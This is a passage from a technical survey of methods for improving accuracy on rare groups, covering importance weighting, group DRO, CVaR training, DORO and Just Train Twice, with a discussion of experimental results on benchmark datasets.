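so a weight of 256 has the same effect as reducing the margin by 5.5. If the model can classify every training example correctly, it can always lower the loss further by scaling up its parameters. The margins then grow without limit, and a fixed shift of 5.5 matters less and less. In the end the model approaches the max-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training examples. That boundary depends on where the examples are and not on their weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, gave a formal account of this.

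The explanation fits Byrd and Lipton's other results. An L2 penalty, which limits parameter size, preserved some of the weights' effect. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training but doesn't limit parameter size, and it didn't help. Removing examples changes the data itself and had a lasting effect. The penalty may not be reliable, though. In a later replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), it restored some of the effect on balanced CIFAR-10 classes but none when the classes were imbalanced.

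But Byrd and Lipton found that the weights still had an effect after 1,000 epochs in residual networks with batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network. ResNet-50 is such a network, which may be part of the reason group DRO kept a 17-point lead on Waterbirds in the standard setting. Sagawa and colleagues don't explain this difference.

### Memorizing the rare group

The max-margin classifier ignores the weights, but that alone doesn't make it bad for rare groups. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied why it often is. They trained networks of different sizes on CelebA with group-balancing weights. The smallest network got 25.6% of the worst group's test images wrong, while networks large enough to fit every training image got more than 60% wrong, despite better average accuracy.

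They propose that large networks favor solutions that require memorizing few examples. They illustrate this with a simulation that has 3,000 training points, 10% of them in minority groups, and two sources of information about the label. The spurious source is very precise but points to the wrong label in the minority groups. The other source is valid in every group but noisy, and the best classifier based on it alone would be wrong about 16% of the time. A model therefore has to memorize the 300 minority points if it relies on the spurious source, and about 480 points if it relies on the valid one. Large models relied on the spurious source and got about 55% of the worst group's test points wrong. When all the groups were the same size, relying on the spurious source would have required memorizing 1,500 points, and large models did better on the worst group than small ones.

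This also explains why removing data can work where weighting fails. Weighting keeps all the majority examples, so a network that uses the shortcut still has fewer examples to memorize. The shortcut loses this advantage in a group-balanced subset. On CelebA, such a subset contains only 3.4% of the training images, but a large network trained on it had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the small weighted network. Their average errors were about the same, at 11.1% and 11.3%.

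### The theorem on generalized reweighting

All these results concern fixed weights, while group DRO changes its weights throughout training. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, proved that changing the weights makes no difference in some settings. They define generalized reweighting as any method that gives each example a weight at each step and takes a gradient step on the weighted loss. This covers average-loss training, class and group balancing, group DRO, CVaR and chi-square DRO.

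The simplest version concerns a linear model that predicts ⟨θ, x⟩ for an input x and is trained by gradient descent on the squared loss. The inputs x₁, …, xₙ must be linearly independent, which requires at least as many parameters as examples. If the training error then goes to zero, θ converges to a solution that depends on the data and the starting point but not on the weights given to the examples. Average-loss training from the same starting point therefore reaches the same solution.

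The proof follows from the form of the update. With learning rate η and weights qᵢ, one step is

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η Σᵢ qᵢ(t) · (⟨θ(t), xᵢ⟩ − yᵢ) · xᵢ

Each example can only move θ along its own input xᵢ. So however the examples are weighted, the total change in θ from its starting value is a linear combination of the n inputs, with n unknown coefficients. Fitting the n labels exactly gives n equations, which have exactly one solution because the inputs are linearly independent.

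Suppose a model has three parameters, all starting at 0, and is trained on two examples: the input (1, 0, 0) with label 1 and the input (0, 1, 0) with label −1. Many models fit both examples, since the third parameter can have any value. But training never changes the third parameter, because both inputs are 0 in that position, so every weighting of the examples leads to (1, −1, 0). If the first example has 100 times the weight of the second, the second parameter still converges to −1, but about 100 times more slowly than the first converges to 1.

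Zhai and colleagues illustrated the theorem with six images of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, five zeros and a one. They trained a linear model with 784 parameters using average loss, group-balancing weights and group DRO, and all three methods converged to the same parameters. With a small L2 penalty (0.1), they still reached the same solution. With a penalty of 10, the training loss stayed above zero and the solutions differed. This experiment checks the mathematics but provides little evidence about realistic tasks.

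The argument extends to very wide neural networks because their parameters barely move during training, so they behave almost like linear models. For squared loss, the difference between a reweighted network's predictions and those from average-loss training shrinks at least as fast as the width to the power −1/4, so halving the bound takes 16 times the width. The predictions also stay close under a weak L2 penalty if the training loss is small. When that loss stays below ε, the predictions of a very wide network differ by at most an amount proportional to √ε. For cross-entropy, every reweighting of a linear model leads to the max-margin classifier if the example weights converge to positive values. The result for wide networks is weaker, since it requires an L2 penalty and applies only to inputs that the max-margin classifier labels with enough confidence.

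### What the theorem does not cover

The theorem explains group DRO's failure on CelebA and MultiNLI in the standard setting, although ResNet-50 and BERT are not infinitely wide. It does not apply to the settings in which group DRO worked, where a strong penalty or early stopping kept the training loss away from zero. Zhai and colleagues list among their assumptions that training doesn't stop early, so their paper's title is broader than the result. They respond that in most real applications these methods fail to beat average-loss training even with early stopping, but that is an empirical claim that doesn't follow from the theorem. In the thesis *Contextures*, Zhai (2025) still concludes that reweighting usually doesn't work as expected when the data distribution changes.

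The theorem also may not apply to models with fewer parameters than training examples. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies weighting in one such case, where only a network's last layer is refit.

The penalty also does not have to cause many training errors. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, group DRO still classified 99.1% of the training images correctly and reached 84.6% accuracy on the worst test group. The theory requires the training loss to stay well above zero, which is possible even when a model classifies nearly everything correctly, if its margins are small.

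In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) analyze what happens before training converges. They trained a small network on four MNIST digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. With ordinary cross-entropy, the network learned to tell the two common digits apart by step 40 but took until step 183 to do the same for the two rare ones. With class-balancing weights, it had made similar progress on all four by step 70.

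Their simplified model reaches the same end point with and without weights, as in the theorem, but by a different path. If the common classes have R times as many examples as the rare ones, an unweighted model takes about √R times as long to tell the rare classes apart as the common ones. Weights inversely proportional to the square root of class size make these times equal. Weights can therefore help if training stops between the two unweighted times, even though they would have no effect in the end. The analysis covers only rare classes. Rare groups within a class, such as blond men, may behave differently because the network can also use a shortcut.

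Stopping early is common for language models. Engineers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, while Byrd and Lipton had to train it for more than 100 before the effect of extreme weights settled. Choosing when to stop is difficult. In their tuned comparison, Sagawa and colleagues chose the stopping point using validation data with group labels.

### Changing the loss instead

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, replied to the earlier results on fixed weights. (To interpolate is to fit every training example.) They argue that the problem is the exponential tail of cross-entropy, and not the size of the network. Their alternative loss falls off as a power of the margin, for example 1/z. A weight w then gives

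w / z = 1 / (z/w)

which has the same effect as dividing the margin by w. Unlike subtracting a constant, this matters just as much when all margins are large. For linear models, Wang and colleagues prove that the final boundary depends on the weights and leaves more room around examples with higher weights.

The best weights are surprisingly large. When one class is τ times as common as the other, the proof uses weights of about τ³ for the rare class, or about 1,000 for a 10 to 1 imbalance. The error on balanced test data then goes to zero as the problem grows, provided the classes are far enough apart. The max-margin classifier has an error of at least 1/8 if the imbalance is severe.

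Wang and colleagues tested the idea on an imbalanced set of CIFAR-10 cats and dogs and on a 2% sample of CelebA with only 33 images in the smallest group. They trained networks without regularization, continuing after training accuracy reached 100%, and ran each setting ten times. With weights, the new loss beat cross-entropy by up to 9 points on balanced test data. Raising the weights to a higher power helped further, but training became unstable before the exponent reached 3, the value the theory recommends.

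These results show that weights can still help when a model fits all its training data. The new loss's practical advantage is smaller, because early stopping also improved weighted cross-entropy. Among early-stopped models, the new loss had a statistically significant lead only on CIFAR-10. Training on a balanced subset with ordinary cross-entropy was also highly competitive.

### Group DRO on larger language models

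*STaR-DRO* (Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues, 2026) tested group DRO on Llama language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The models had to find and label nine types of communication, such as shared decision-making or giving information, in messages between patients and clinicians. These types served as the groups, and the training set had only 1,268 sentences. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, standard group DRO lowered the three smaller models' F1, a score that combines precision and recall, by an average of 1.9 points.

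Fodeh and colleagues attribute this partly to noise. A small batch contains few or no examples of a rare type, so the measured loss for that type fluctuates between batches, and so do the group weights. Standard group DRO also takes weight away from easier groups whenever it favors a hard one. Their variant averages each group's loss over many steps, gives extra weight only to groups that stay hard, and never reduces the weight of the others. It beat ordinary fine-tuning by 1.1 points of F1 on average and standard group DRO by 2.2.

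It also lowered the groups' validation loss by an average of 21.3% relative to ordinary fine-tuning and 14.8% relative to standard group DRO. These figures suggest that standard group DRO reduced the loss by roughly 8% relative to ordinary fine-tuning, even though its labels were less accurate. Regularization mattered here too. A stronger setting improved all nine groups and narrowed the range of their losses from 0.22–0.34 to 0.21–0.29.

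## CVaR training: why the highest losses often miss the rare group

Unlike group DRO, CVaR training needs no group labels, but it helps a rare group only if the group's members are among the fraction α of examples with the highest losses. In several experiments, most of the rare group's members were outside that fraction.

### Sorting the losses in each batch

Finding the worst fraction of the whole training set would require computing every loss again after every update. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) analyzes a cheaper method, which applies CVaR to one small batch at a time:

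1. Draw a batch of B examples and compute their losses.
2. Sort the losses and keep the αB highest.
3. Update the model by gradient descent on the mean of those losses, then draw a new batch.

For convex losses, the number of gradient evaluations this takes doesn't depend on the size of the training set or the number of parameters.

Suppose a training set has 1,000 cases. Ten belong to a rare group and have a loss of 2 each, ten are mislabeled ordinary cases with a loss of 5 each, and the other 980 have a loss of 0.1.

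| α | CVaR | Weight on mislabeled cases | Weight on rare group | Weight on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.00 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2% | 3.50 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 10% | 0.78 | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| 100% (average loss) | 0.17 | 1% | 1% | 98% |

At α = 1%, exactly the rare group's share, the group gets no weight. The theoretical guarantee still holds, since the group's mean loss of 2 is below the CVaR of 5. But it doesn't help training here, because the objective stays at 5 whether the rare group's loss is 2 or 0.

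Mislabeled cases do more damage if the model can't tell them apart from correctly labeled ones. Leave the rare group aside, and suppose that there are two classes and that the model gives the usual label a probability of p on every ordinary case. Its loss is −ln p on the 980 correctly labeled cases and −ln(1 − p) on the ten mislabeled ones. If ε is the mislabeled share, here 1%, the p that minimizes CVaR is

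p = 1 − ε/α

or ½ if that is larger. Average-loss training makes the model 99% confident on ordinary cases, and CVaR at α = 10% makes it 90% confident. At α = 2% or less, the best model is a coin flip on 99% of the data.

Small batches soften this effect. With α = 1% and batches of 100, each update uses only the highest loss in the batch. That case is mislabeled nearly two-thirds of the time, but a little under a quarter of batches contain a rare case and no mislabeled one, so the rare group gets some weight. The average batch CVaR is about 3.7 instead of 5. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* gives a bound on this bias, which grows as αB (α times the batch size) shrinks. So when α is small, batch training minimizes a noticeably milder objective than the one in the theory.

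The same paper includes a test on about 60,000 images of digits, of which 600 were typed and the rest handwritten. Robust training lowered the loss on the worst subgroup by 17.5% to 27% but improved accuracy only slightly.

### Which examples CVaR training selected

Liu and colleagues examined which examples CVaR training selects. At intervals during training, they took the fraction α of training examples with the highest losses and counted how many came from the group on which average-loss training does worst. For each dataset they used the α that gave the best worst-group accuracy on validation data.

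On Waterbirds, α was 0.2, so the selected set contained the 959 photographs with the highest losses out of 4,795. Waterbirds on land are 1.2% of the training data, and their share of the set fluctuated between 1% and 10%. (The 10% figure looks too high, since all 56 of these birds would make up only 5.8% of the set.) At some points the set included as few as 20% of the waterbirds on land, no more than a random fifth of the data would be expected to include.

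On CelebA the best α was 0.00852, which is the share of blond men in the training set, so the selected set was the same size as the group, at 1,387 photographs. Only 13% of the blond men were in it. That is about 15 times as many as chance would give, and it raised blond men's share of the weight from 0.85% in average-loss training to about 13%. About 1,200 photographs of other people received the remaining 87%, and the other 99% of the training set received none. Consistent with this, accuracy on blond men rose from 47.2% to 64.4%, while overall accuracy fell from 95.6% to 82.5%.

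On MultiNLI, the best α was 0.5, and the worst group, neutral pairs with a negation, steadily lost weight during training. CVaR could not have helped this group much anyway, because at α = 0.5 the cap on the weights prevents any example from counting for more than twice its usual share.

On two of the three datasets, the best α was far larger than the rare group's share of the data. A large α prevents all the weight from going to a few examples the model cannot learn, but the guarantee for the rare group no longer holds.

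Liu and colleagues suspect that the constant reshuffling is part of the problem. Once a few updates have lowered a group's losses below the threshold, its weight drops to zero and other examples take its place until its losses rise again. They tested this with their own method, JTT, which gives extra weight to a fixed set of examples that a first model got wrong. On Waterbirds, they updated the set during training so that it contained the current model's errors. Worst-group accuracy was 88.6% when they updated it every 50 epochs, 86.8% every 30, 72.1% every 20 and 77.1% every 10. They retuned the hyperparameters each time, so poor settings are an unlikely explanation. This is one dataset, though, and the current model's errors are not quite the same as the examples with the highest losses.

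In practice, CVaR also needed group labels for choosing hyperparameters, even though its objective doesn't use them. When Liu and colleagues chose the hyperparameters by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, worst-group test accuracy fell from 75.9% to 62.0% on Waterbirds and from 64.4% to 36.1% on CelebA.

### Counting errors instead of losses

These problems come from which examples have high losses, but CVaR has another problem even when all the labels are correct. Zhai and colleagues proved a formula in *Boosted CVaR Classification* which shows that, if the loss only counts errors, CVaR depends on how many errors a model makes and not on which examples it gets wrong.

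Two hypothetical models classify the same 1,000 cases, now all correctly labeled. Model A gets all ten members of the rare group and 20 other cases wrong. Model B gets one member of the rare group and 35 other cases wrong.

| | Errors in the rare group | Total errors | CVaR at α = 10% | CVaR at α = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 of 10 | 30 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Model B | 1 of 10 | 36 | 0.36 | 1 |

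At α = 10%, CVaR ranks model A higher, even though that model fails the entire rare group. Lowering α to 1% to match the group's size doesn't help. Both models make more than ten errors, so the worst 1% of cases are all errors and CVaR gives both models the same score. An earlier result by Hu and colleagues (2018) implies much the same for a family of objectives that includes chi-square DRO.

Both results assume that a model always gives the same answer to the same input. They don't apply to a model that picks at random among several classifiers, because it can have a small chance of error on each of many cases. Zhai and colleagues prove that a randomized model never has a higher CVaR of the error than a deterministic one with the same average error.

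They build such a model by boosting, that is, by training a series of classifiers that each concentrate on the earlier ones' mistakes. After each round, every example gets a weight proportional to

exp(η × number of classifiers so far that got it wrong)

With η = 1, the value they used, an example that three classifiers have missed counts about 20 times as much as one that none has missed. After all the classifiers are trained, a linear program finds the probabilities of choosing each one that minimize CVaR on validation data. Changing α requires recomputing these probabilities but not retraining the classifiers.

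Zhai and colleagues tested this on COMPAS, CelebA, CIFAR-10 and its 100-class version, CIFAR-100, using 50 or 100 classifiers per dataset. At small α, the ensemble had a much lower CVaR of the test error than a single model trained to minimize average loss. At large α, the two were nearly equal because the linear program gave almost all the probability to the first classifier, which was also trained to minimize average loss.

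It is unclear how much of this gain comes from boosting. Zhai and colleagues' own theorem implies that choosing at random among several ordinary models would also do at least as well as one model with the same average error, and they didn't test such a mixture. They also measured only CVaR, which can differ a lot from worst-group accuracy. If every classifier gets the same ten rare cases wrong, choosing among the classifiers at random doesn't improve accuracy on the group.

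The ensemble improves performance on the tail by making the model less accurate on majority cases. Its randomness is also a problem, because someone whose credit card application is rejected could keep applying until they get a more favorable classifier.

### Outliers and unstable training

The result on error counts doesn't apply to CVaR training with a continuous loss. But in *DORO*, Zhai and colleagues found that this training often performs poorly too, and they attributed much of the problem to outliers.

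Zhai and colleagues started with COMPAS, where both CVaR and chi-square DRO were less accurate than average-loss training, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training. They then trained an ordinary model and removed the 200 examples with the highest losses, doing this five times with a new model each time. With 1,000 of the 5,049 training examples gone, both tail objectives became accurate and stable. This improvement doesn't prove that outliers caused the problem, because the procedure also removes hard but valid examples. Stronger evidence came from flipping 20% of the remaining labels at random, which made both tail objectives inaccurate and unstable again but barely affected average-loss training.

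Their remedy, also called DORO, discards the fraction ε of each batch with the highest losses before applying CVaR or chi-square DRO to the rest. In the example with 1,000 cases, ε = 1% removes exactly the ten mislabeled cases, and CVaR at α = 1% then gives all its weight to the rare group. But this works only because the mislabeled cases have higher losses than the rare group. If the rare group had the higher losses, DORO would discard all of it.

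Zhai and colleagues compared the methods on three datasets. The groups overlapped, and the validation data had group labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Average loss | CVaR | CVaR with DORO | Chi-square DRO | Chi-square with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 | 67.3 | 69.2 |
| CelebA | 53.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 | 67.8 | 68.3 |
| CivilComments | 64.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 | 65.6 | 67.2 |

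DORO improved both objectives on every dataset, but some of the gains are small compared with the uncertainty. On CivilComments, for example, the 95% confidence interval for plain CVaR is ±4.4 points. Plain CVaR clearly beat average-loss training only on CelebA, but there it lowered average accuracy from 95.0% to 82.8%.

CVaR training on CelebA was also very unstable. Across epochs, the standard deviation of average accuracy was 11.5 points for CVaR, 4.0 for CVaR with DORO and 0.7 for average-loss training. Worst-group accuracy varied more, with standard deviations of 21.5, 16.8 and 8.6 points respectively. The results therefore depend heavily on when training stops, and Zhai and colleagues found no satisfactory way to choose the stopping point without group labels.

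They also found that the best α on CelebA was much larger than the smallest group's share of about 0.8%. DORO did best at α = 25%. They guess from the best value of ε that about 0.5% of CelebA's examples are outliers. If these were all wrong labels that the model can't recognize, the formula p = 1 − ε/α would put the best confidence on ordinary photographs at 50% for α = 0.8% and 95% for α = 10%. The formula is only a rough guide, because a real network can memorize some wrong labels, but it may explain why setting α to the size of the rare group works so badly.

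### Separating noise from shift

Discarding the highest losses can't tell a noisy example from a neglected one. When the data come from known sources, such as hospitals or city districts, it is possible to do better. Londschien (2026), in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*, splits the mean squared error in each source into two parts:

mean squared error = (average residual)² + variance of the residuals

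where a residual is the true value minus the prediction. The first part is large when the model is systematically too high or too low for that source, and the second is large when the source is noisy.

Suppose one hospital's residuals have a mean of 0 and a variance of 9, and another's have a mean of 2 and a variance of 1. Their mean squared errors are 9 and 5. CVaR or group DRO would focus on the first hospital and neglect the second. But the first hospital's errors may be noise that no model could predict, while adding 2 to every prediction for the second would lower its error from 5 to 1.

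Londschien therefore applies CVaR only to the squared average residuals and takes an ordinary average of the variances. In one simulation, 80% of the data were ordinary, 10% came from a noisy source and 10% came from a source with a large shift in the inputs. CVaR on the total error gave extra weight to the noisy source, so it did worse than anchor regression, an older method that penalizes the average of the squared average residuals.

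Londschien also trained models to predict New York taxi fares from about six million trips in July 2019, with 261 pickup zones as the sources. He tested them on trips from April 2020, during the pandemic. With a smaller α and a weaker penalty, the new method lowered the error in the worst 10% of zones and left the overall error about the same. This held for linear models, boosted trees and a neural network. The method requires a source label for each example, so it doesn't solve the problem of unlabeled groups. Its theoretical guarantee covers only linear models.

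### Robust training without groups on the Adult data

A comparison on the Adult income data shows how large the gap can be between robust training with and without group labels. In *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025) divided 47,621 people into six groups by race (White, Black or other) and whether they earned more than $50,000. They also changed the training data so that all education levels were equally common, but kept the natural proportions in the test data. The table gives averages over ten runs.

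| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Mean accuracy over the six groups |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 8.2% | 54.7% |
| DRO without groups | 2.9% | 51.7% |
| Group DRO | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| Group DRO with perturbed inputs | 61.3% | 71.5% |

The last row is Konti and colleagues' own method. The DRO in the second row changes each example slightly in whatever way raises its loss and trains on the result, whereas CVaR gives more weight to examples with high losses. This DRO protects against small changes in the inputs, and there is no particular reason why that should help a rare group. Its result is therefore not direct evidence against CVaR.

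The low scores also seem to reflect failure on one class, high earners, more than failure on a minority. A model that predicted a low income for everyone would score 100% on three of the groups and 0% on the other three, for a mean of 50%. The first two methods came close to this, scoring about 100% on their best group and almost 0% on their worst. Because the groups are partly defined by income, group DRO can correct the shortage of high earners in the Adult data as well as any imbalance between races. Konti and colleagues didn't test average-loss training with balanced classes, so we can't tell how much of group DRO's 48-point lead over average-loss training depends on knowing people's race.

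## Just Train Twice: giving more weight to a first model's mistakes

Just Train Twice (JTT), which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2021, trains one model, then trains a second with more weight on the examples the first got wrong. It chooses these examples only once, whereas CVaR training keeps changing which examples get extra weight. On CelebA, JTT classified 81.1% of blond men correctly, compared with 64.4% for CVaR. It used no group labels in the training set but needed them for tuning, and part of its gain came from correcting the imbalance between classes.

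### The algorithm

JTT has four steps:

1. Train a first model on the average loss, but only for T epochs.
2. Collect the training examples that this model misclassifies. These form the error set.
3. Build a new training set that contains each example in the error set λ times and every other example once. (This λ has nothing to do with the L2 penalty.)
4. Train a second model on the average loss over the new set, and discard the first.

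If E is the error set, the second model minimizes

λ · Σ_{i in E} ℓᵢ + Σ_{i not in E} ℓᵢ

so λ = 1 gives ordinary average-loss training.

The first model has to learn the shortcut without memorizing the exceptions. If it fits every training example, the error set is empty. Sagawa and colleagues found that average-loss training with a strong L2 penalty leaves many errors on rare groups, and JTT uses these errors. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues used the same strong penalty and trained the first model for T = 60 epochs. One epoch was enough on CelebA, and two on each of the text datasets. When they varied T from 20 to 100 on Waterbirds, the second model did well between 40 and 60 and worse at both extremes.

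Rare classes can enter the error set for a similar reason. In Zhao and Thrampoulidis's experiment with four digits, the unweighted network didn't separate the common digits from the rare ones until about step 150, long after it had learned to tell the common ones apart. A first model whose training stopped between those two points would misclassify many of the rare digits, even though no shortcut is involved.

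### Learning from Failure

JTT simplifies an earlier method. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) trained two networks side by side and made one of them rely on the shortcut as much as possible.

They started by observing that a spurious correlation does harm only when it is easier to learn than the real task. In one experiment, they colored handwritten digits so that 99% of the images of each digit had the same color. A network trained to recognize the digits was only 50.3% accurate on test images without this correlation, compared with 96.4% for a network trained on uncorrelated data. But when the task was to recognize the color, the correlation with the digits made almost no difference. The order of learning also differed: when the correlation was harmful, the loss on examples that fit it quickly fell toward zero, while the loss on the exceptions rose at first and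 fell only later.

To strengthen this tendency, the first network uses a loss called generalized cross-entropy,

(1 − p^q) / q

where p is the probability that the network gives the correct label and q is between 0 and 1. Its gradient is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^q. With q = 0.5, an example with p = 0.81 keeps 90% of its gradient, while one with p = 0.04 keeps only 20%. The network therefore learns mostly from examples it already gets right.

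The second network trains on ordinary cross-entropy, with each example weighted by

L₁ / (L₁ + L₂)

where L₁ and L₂ are the two networks' cross-entropy losses on it. Suppose the first network gives the correct label of a rare example a probability of 10% and the second gives it 50%. The example's weight is then 0.77. For a common example with probabilities of 99% and 80%, the weight is 0.04.

This raised accuracy on the colored digits from 50.3% to 74.0%. The gain disappeared when Nam and colleagues used ordinary cross-entropy for the first network as well, with accuracy at 49.9%. They explain that the first network then learned some of the real task along with the shortcut. JTT also uses ordinary cross-entropy for its first model, but relies on a short training run and regularization to keep it from learning too much.

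### Results on the four datasets

Liu and colleagues compared JTT with average-loss training, CVaR, Learning from Failure and group DRO. They used worst-group accuracy on the validation set to tune every method they ran, and took the group DRO results on the first three datasets from Sagawa and colleagues. The table gives worst-group accuracy followed by average accuracy, in percent. CivilComments is the sixteen-group version.

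| Dataset | Average loss | CVaR | Learning from Failure | JTT | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 / 97.3 | 75.9 / 96.0 | 78.0 / 91.2 | 86.7 / 93.3 | 91.4 / 93.5 |
| CelebA | 47.2 / 95.6 | 64.4 / 82.5 | 77.2 / 85.1 | 81.1 / 88.0 | 88.9 / 92.9 |
| MultiNLI | 67.9 / 82.4 | 68.0 / 82.0 | 70.2 / 80.8 | 72.6 / 78.6 | 77.7 / 81.4 |
| CivilComments | 57.4 / 92.6 | 60.5 / 92.5 | 58.8 / 92.5 | 69.3 / 91.1 | 69.9 / 88.9 |

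Among the methods that used no group labels in the training set, JTT had the highest worst-group accuracy on all four datasets. On average it closed 75% of the gap between average-loss training and group DRO, but the share varied from 48% on MultiNLI to 95% on CivilComments.

Compared with average-loss training, JTT lowered average accuracy by a mean of 4.2 points across the four datasets. The largest drop was 7.6 points on CelebA, where group DRO's drop was 2.7. On the CelebA test set, JTT makes about 1,500 more errors overall but misclassifies only about 60 fewer blond men (34 instead of 95). Whether that is a good trade depends on how much worse an error on the rare group is than an error on anyone else.

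### What is in the error set

The Waterbirds training set has only 56 images of waterbirds on land, and 49 of them (87.5%) were in the error set. Those 49 made up 19.1% of the error set, so it had about 257 images. Liu and colleagues also report how overrepresented each group was, which gives approximate counts for the others. The last column is each group's share of the second training run at λ = 100, the value they chose for Waterbirds.

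| Waterbirds group | Training images | In the error set (approx.) | Share of training set | Share of second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 49 | 1.2% | 16.2% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 69 | 3.8% | 23.2% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 136 | 22.0% | 48.0% |
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 3 | 73.0% | 12.6% |

For the first row, the 49 waterbirds on land in the error set appear 100 times each and the other 7 appear once each, for a total of 4,907 entries. The new training set has 257 × 100 + 4,538 = 30,238 entries, so waterbirds on land make up 16.2% of it.

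These weights make the shortcut almost useless. In the original data, 85% of the birds on water are waterbirds, compared with 2% of the birds on land. In the second run, the figures are 67% and 56%, so a model that used only the background would do best by answering "waterbird" every time.

Only about a fifth of the error set comes from the worst group, but this doesn't seem to matter much. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) has a similar result for another way of finding rare examples without group labels. Its method flagged about twice as many Waterbirds images as the rare groups contained, yet retraining with the flagged images raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%. Extra weight does little harm on common examples the model already classifies correctly, but rare examples the method misses get no help. The paper's result comes from a single run on one dataset, however.

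On CelebA, the error set contained 94.7% of the blond men, who made up only 9.4% of the set. With λ = 50, they made up about 7.8% of the second run's training data. CVaR gave blond men more weight overall, but spread it over only 13% of them at a time.

### How much of JTT is class balancing

More than half of the Waterbirds error set consists of waterbirds on water, where the background matches the correct label, so the shortcut can't explain these errors. Liu and colleagues suspect that the first model is biased toward predicting "landbird" because waterbirds are the rarer class. JTT therefore also overcorrects the class imbalance, raising waterbirds from 23% of the original data to 64% of the data in the second run. On CelebA, about three-quarters of the error set are blond women, and the blond class goes from 15% to roughly 72%.

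To test whether this matters, Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water from the error set, so that each appeared only once in the second run. Worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. This suggests that class balance contributes to JTT's success, but the removal also creates a new shortcut in the opposite direction. At the same λ, about 82% of the waterbirds in the second run would be on land and about 65% of the landbirds on water. The 6-point drop could come from the change in class balance or from the new shortcut.

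A second test replaced every image in the error set with a random image from the same group. Accuracy fell by only 0.7 points, to 86%. So JTT seems to work mainly by changing how much weight each group gets, and it makes little difference which members of a group the first model got wrong. The test is less informative about waterbirds on land than about the other groups. The error set already included 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, so any random 49 would be mostly the same images, while most of the replacements in the other groups must have been new.

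Mixing groups during the replacement lowered worst-group accuracy much more. In another version, Liu and colleagues replaced the error-set images whose background matched the bird with random training images whose background also matched. Nearly all the originals were waterbirds, but about 77% of the matching images in the training set are landbirds on land, so most of the replacements were landbirds, the more common class. Worst-group accuracy fell significantly, which again points to class balance.

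Knowing exactly which examples contradict the shortcut is also not enough. When Liu and colleagues used the true group labels to upweight only these examples, worst-group accuracy was 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, far below JTT. On CelebA, the examples that contradict the shortcut are 1,387 blond men and 71,629 non-blond women. Because both groups get the same weight per example, blond men always make up less than 2% of the total weight, however much the examples are upweighted, and the non-blond class becomes even more dominant.

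On CivilComments, JTT was close to plain class balancing. The first model missed about 96% of the toxic comments that mention an identity, so it must have labeled almost every comment non-toxic. Its error set was almost entirely toxic comments and about as large as the toxic class. Repeating that set six times, as Liu and colleagues did, would raise the toxic share of the data from 11% to around 40%. They acknowledge that balancing the labels does about as well as group DRO on this dataset.

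The MultiNLI result is the best evidence that JTT does more than balance classes, since the dataset's three classes are already equal in size. JTT improved worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI by 4.7 points. The improvement is modest, perhaps because the error set was unselective. It contained about 30% of the training data, and only 2.2% of those examples came from the worst group.

The error set also has to stay fixed for long enough. In the comparison with CVaR, updating it every 10 or 20 epochs lowered JTT's score on Waterbirds by about 10 to 15 points, while updating it every 50 did no harm.

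### JTT still needs group labels for tuning

JTT needs no group labels in the training set, but Liu and colleagues used group labels in the validation set to choose T, λ, the learning rate, the L2 penalty and the stopping point. When they chose these by average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy collapsed:

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | Waterbirds, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average |
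|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |

These results are worse than the 72.6% and 47.2% for average-loss training, but the comparison is unfair to JTT because the average-loss models were tuned for worst-group accuracy. Tuning for average accuracy usually led to a weaker penalty and more epochs, and group DRO also lost its advantage under those conditions. A large λ also tends to lower average accuracy, so this tuning discourages the large λ that makes JTT effective.

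The validation set can be fairly small. Liu and colleagues repeated the tuning with only part of it:

| Part of the validation set | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| All | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| One-fifth | 84.0% | 81.1% |
| One-tenth | 86.9% | 81.1% |
| One-twentieth | 76.0% | 82.2% |

(The paper's caption says that performance drops on CelebA at one-twentieth, but the figures show the drop on Waterbirds.) A tenth of the Waterbirds validation set is only 119 images. A twentieth would include about seven waterbirds on land, so each one would change the group's measured accuracy by 14 points. It is not surprising that the tuning then chose a worse model. CelebA's validation set is much larger, so a twentieth of it still has 993 images. The identical results suggest that the tuning kept choosing the same settings, which is more likely when there are only a few to choose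 from.

These labels may have a better use than tuning, however. Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, used half of the labeled validation data to refit a network's last layer and the other half to select the model. With a twentieth of the validation set, they reached 87.8% on Waterbirds and 87.3% on CelebA, compared with JTT's 76.0% and 82.2%.

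### Mislabeled examples and newer methods

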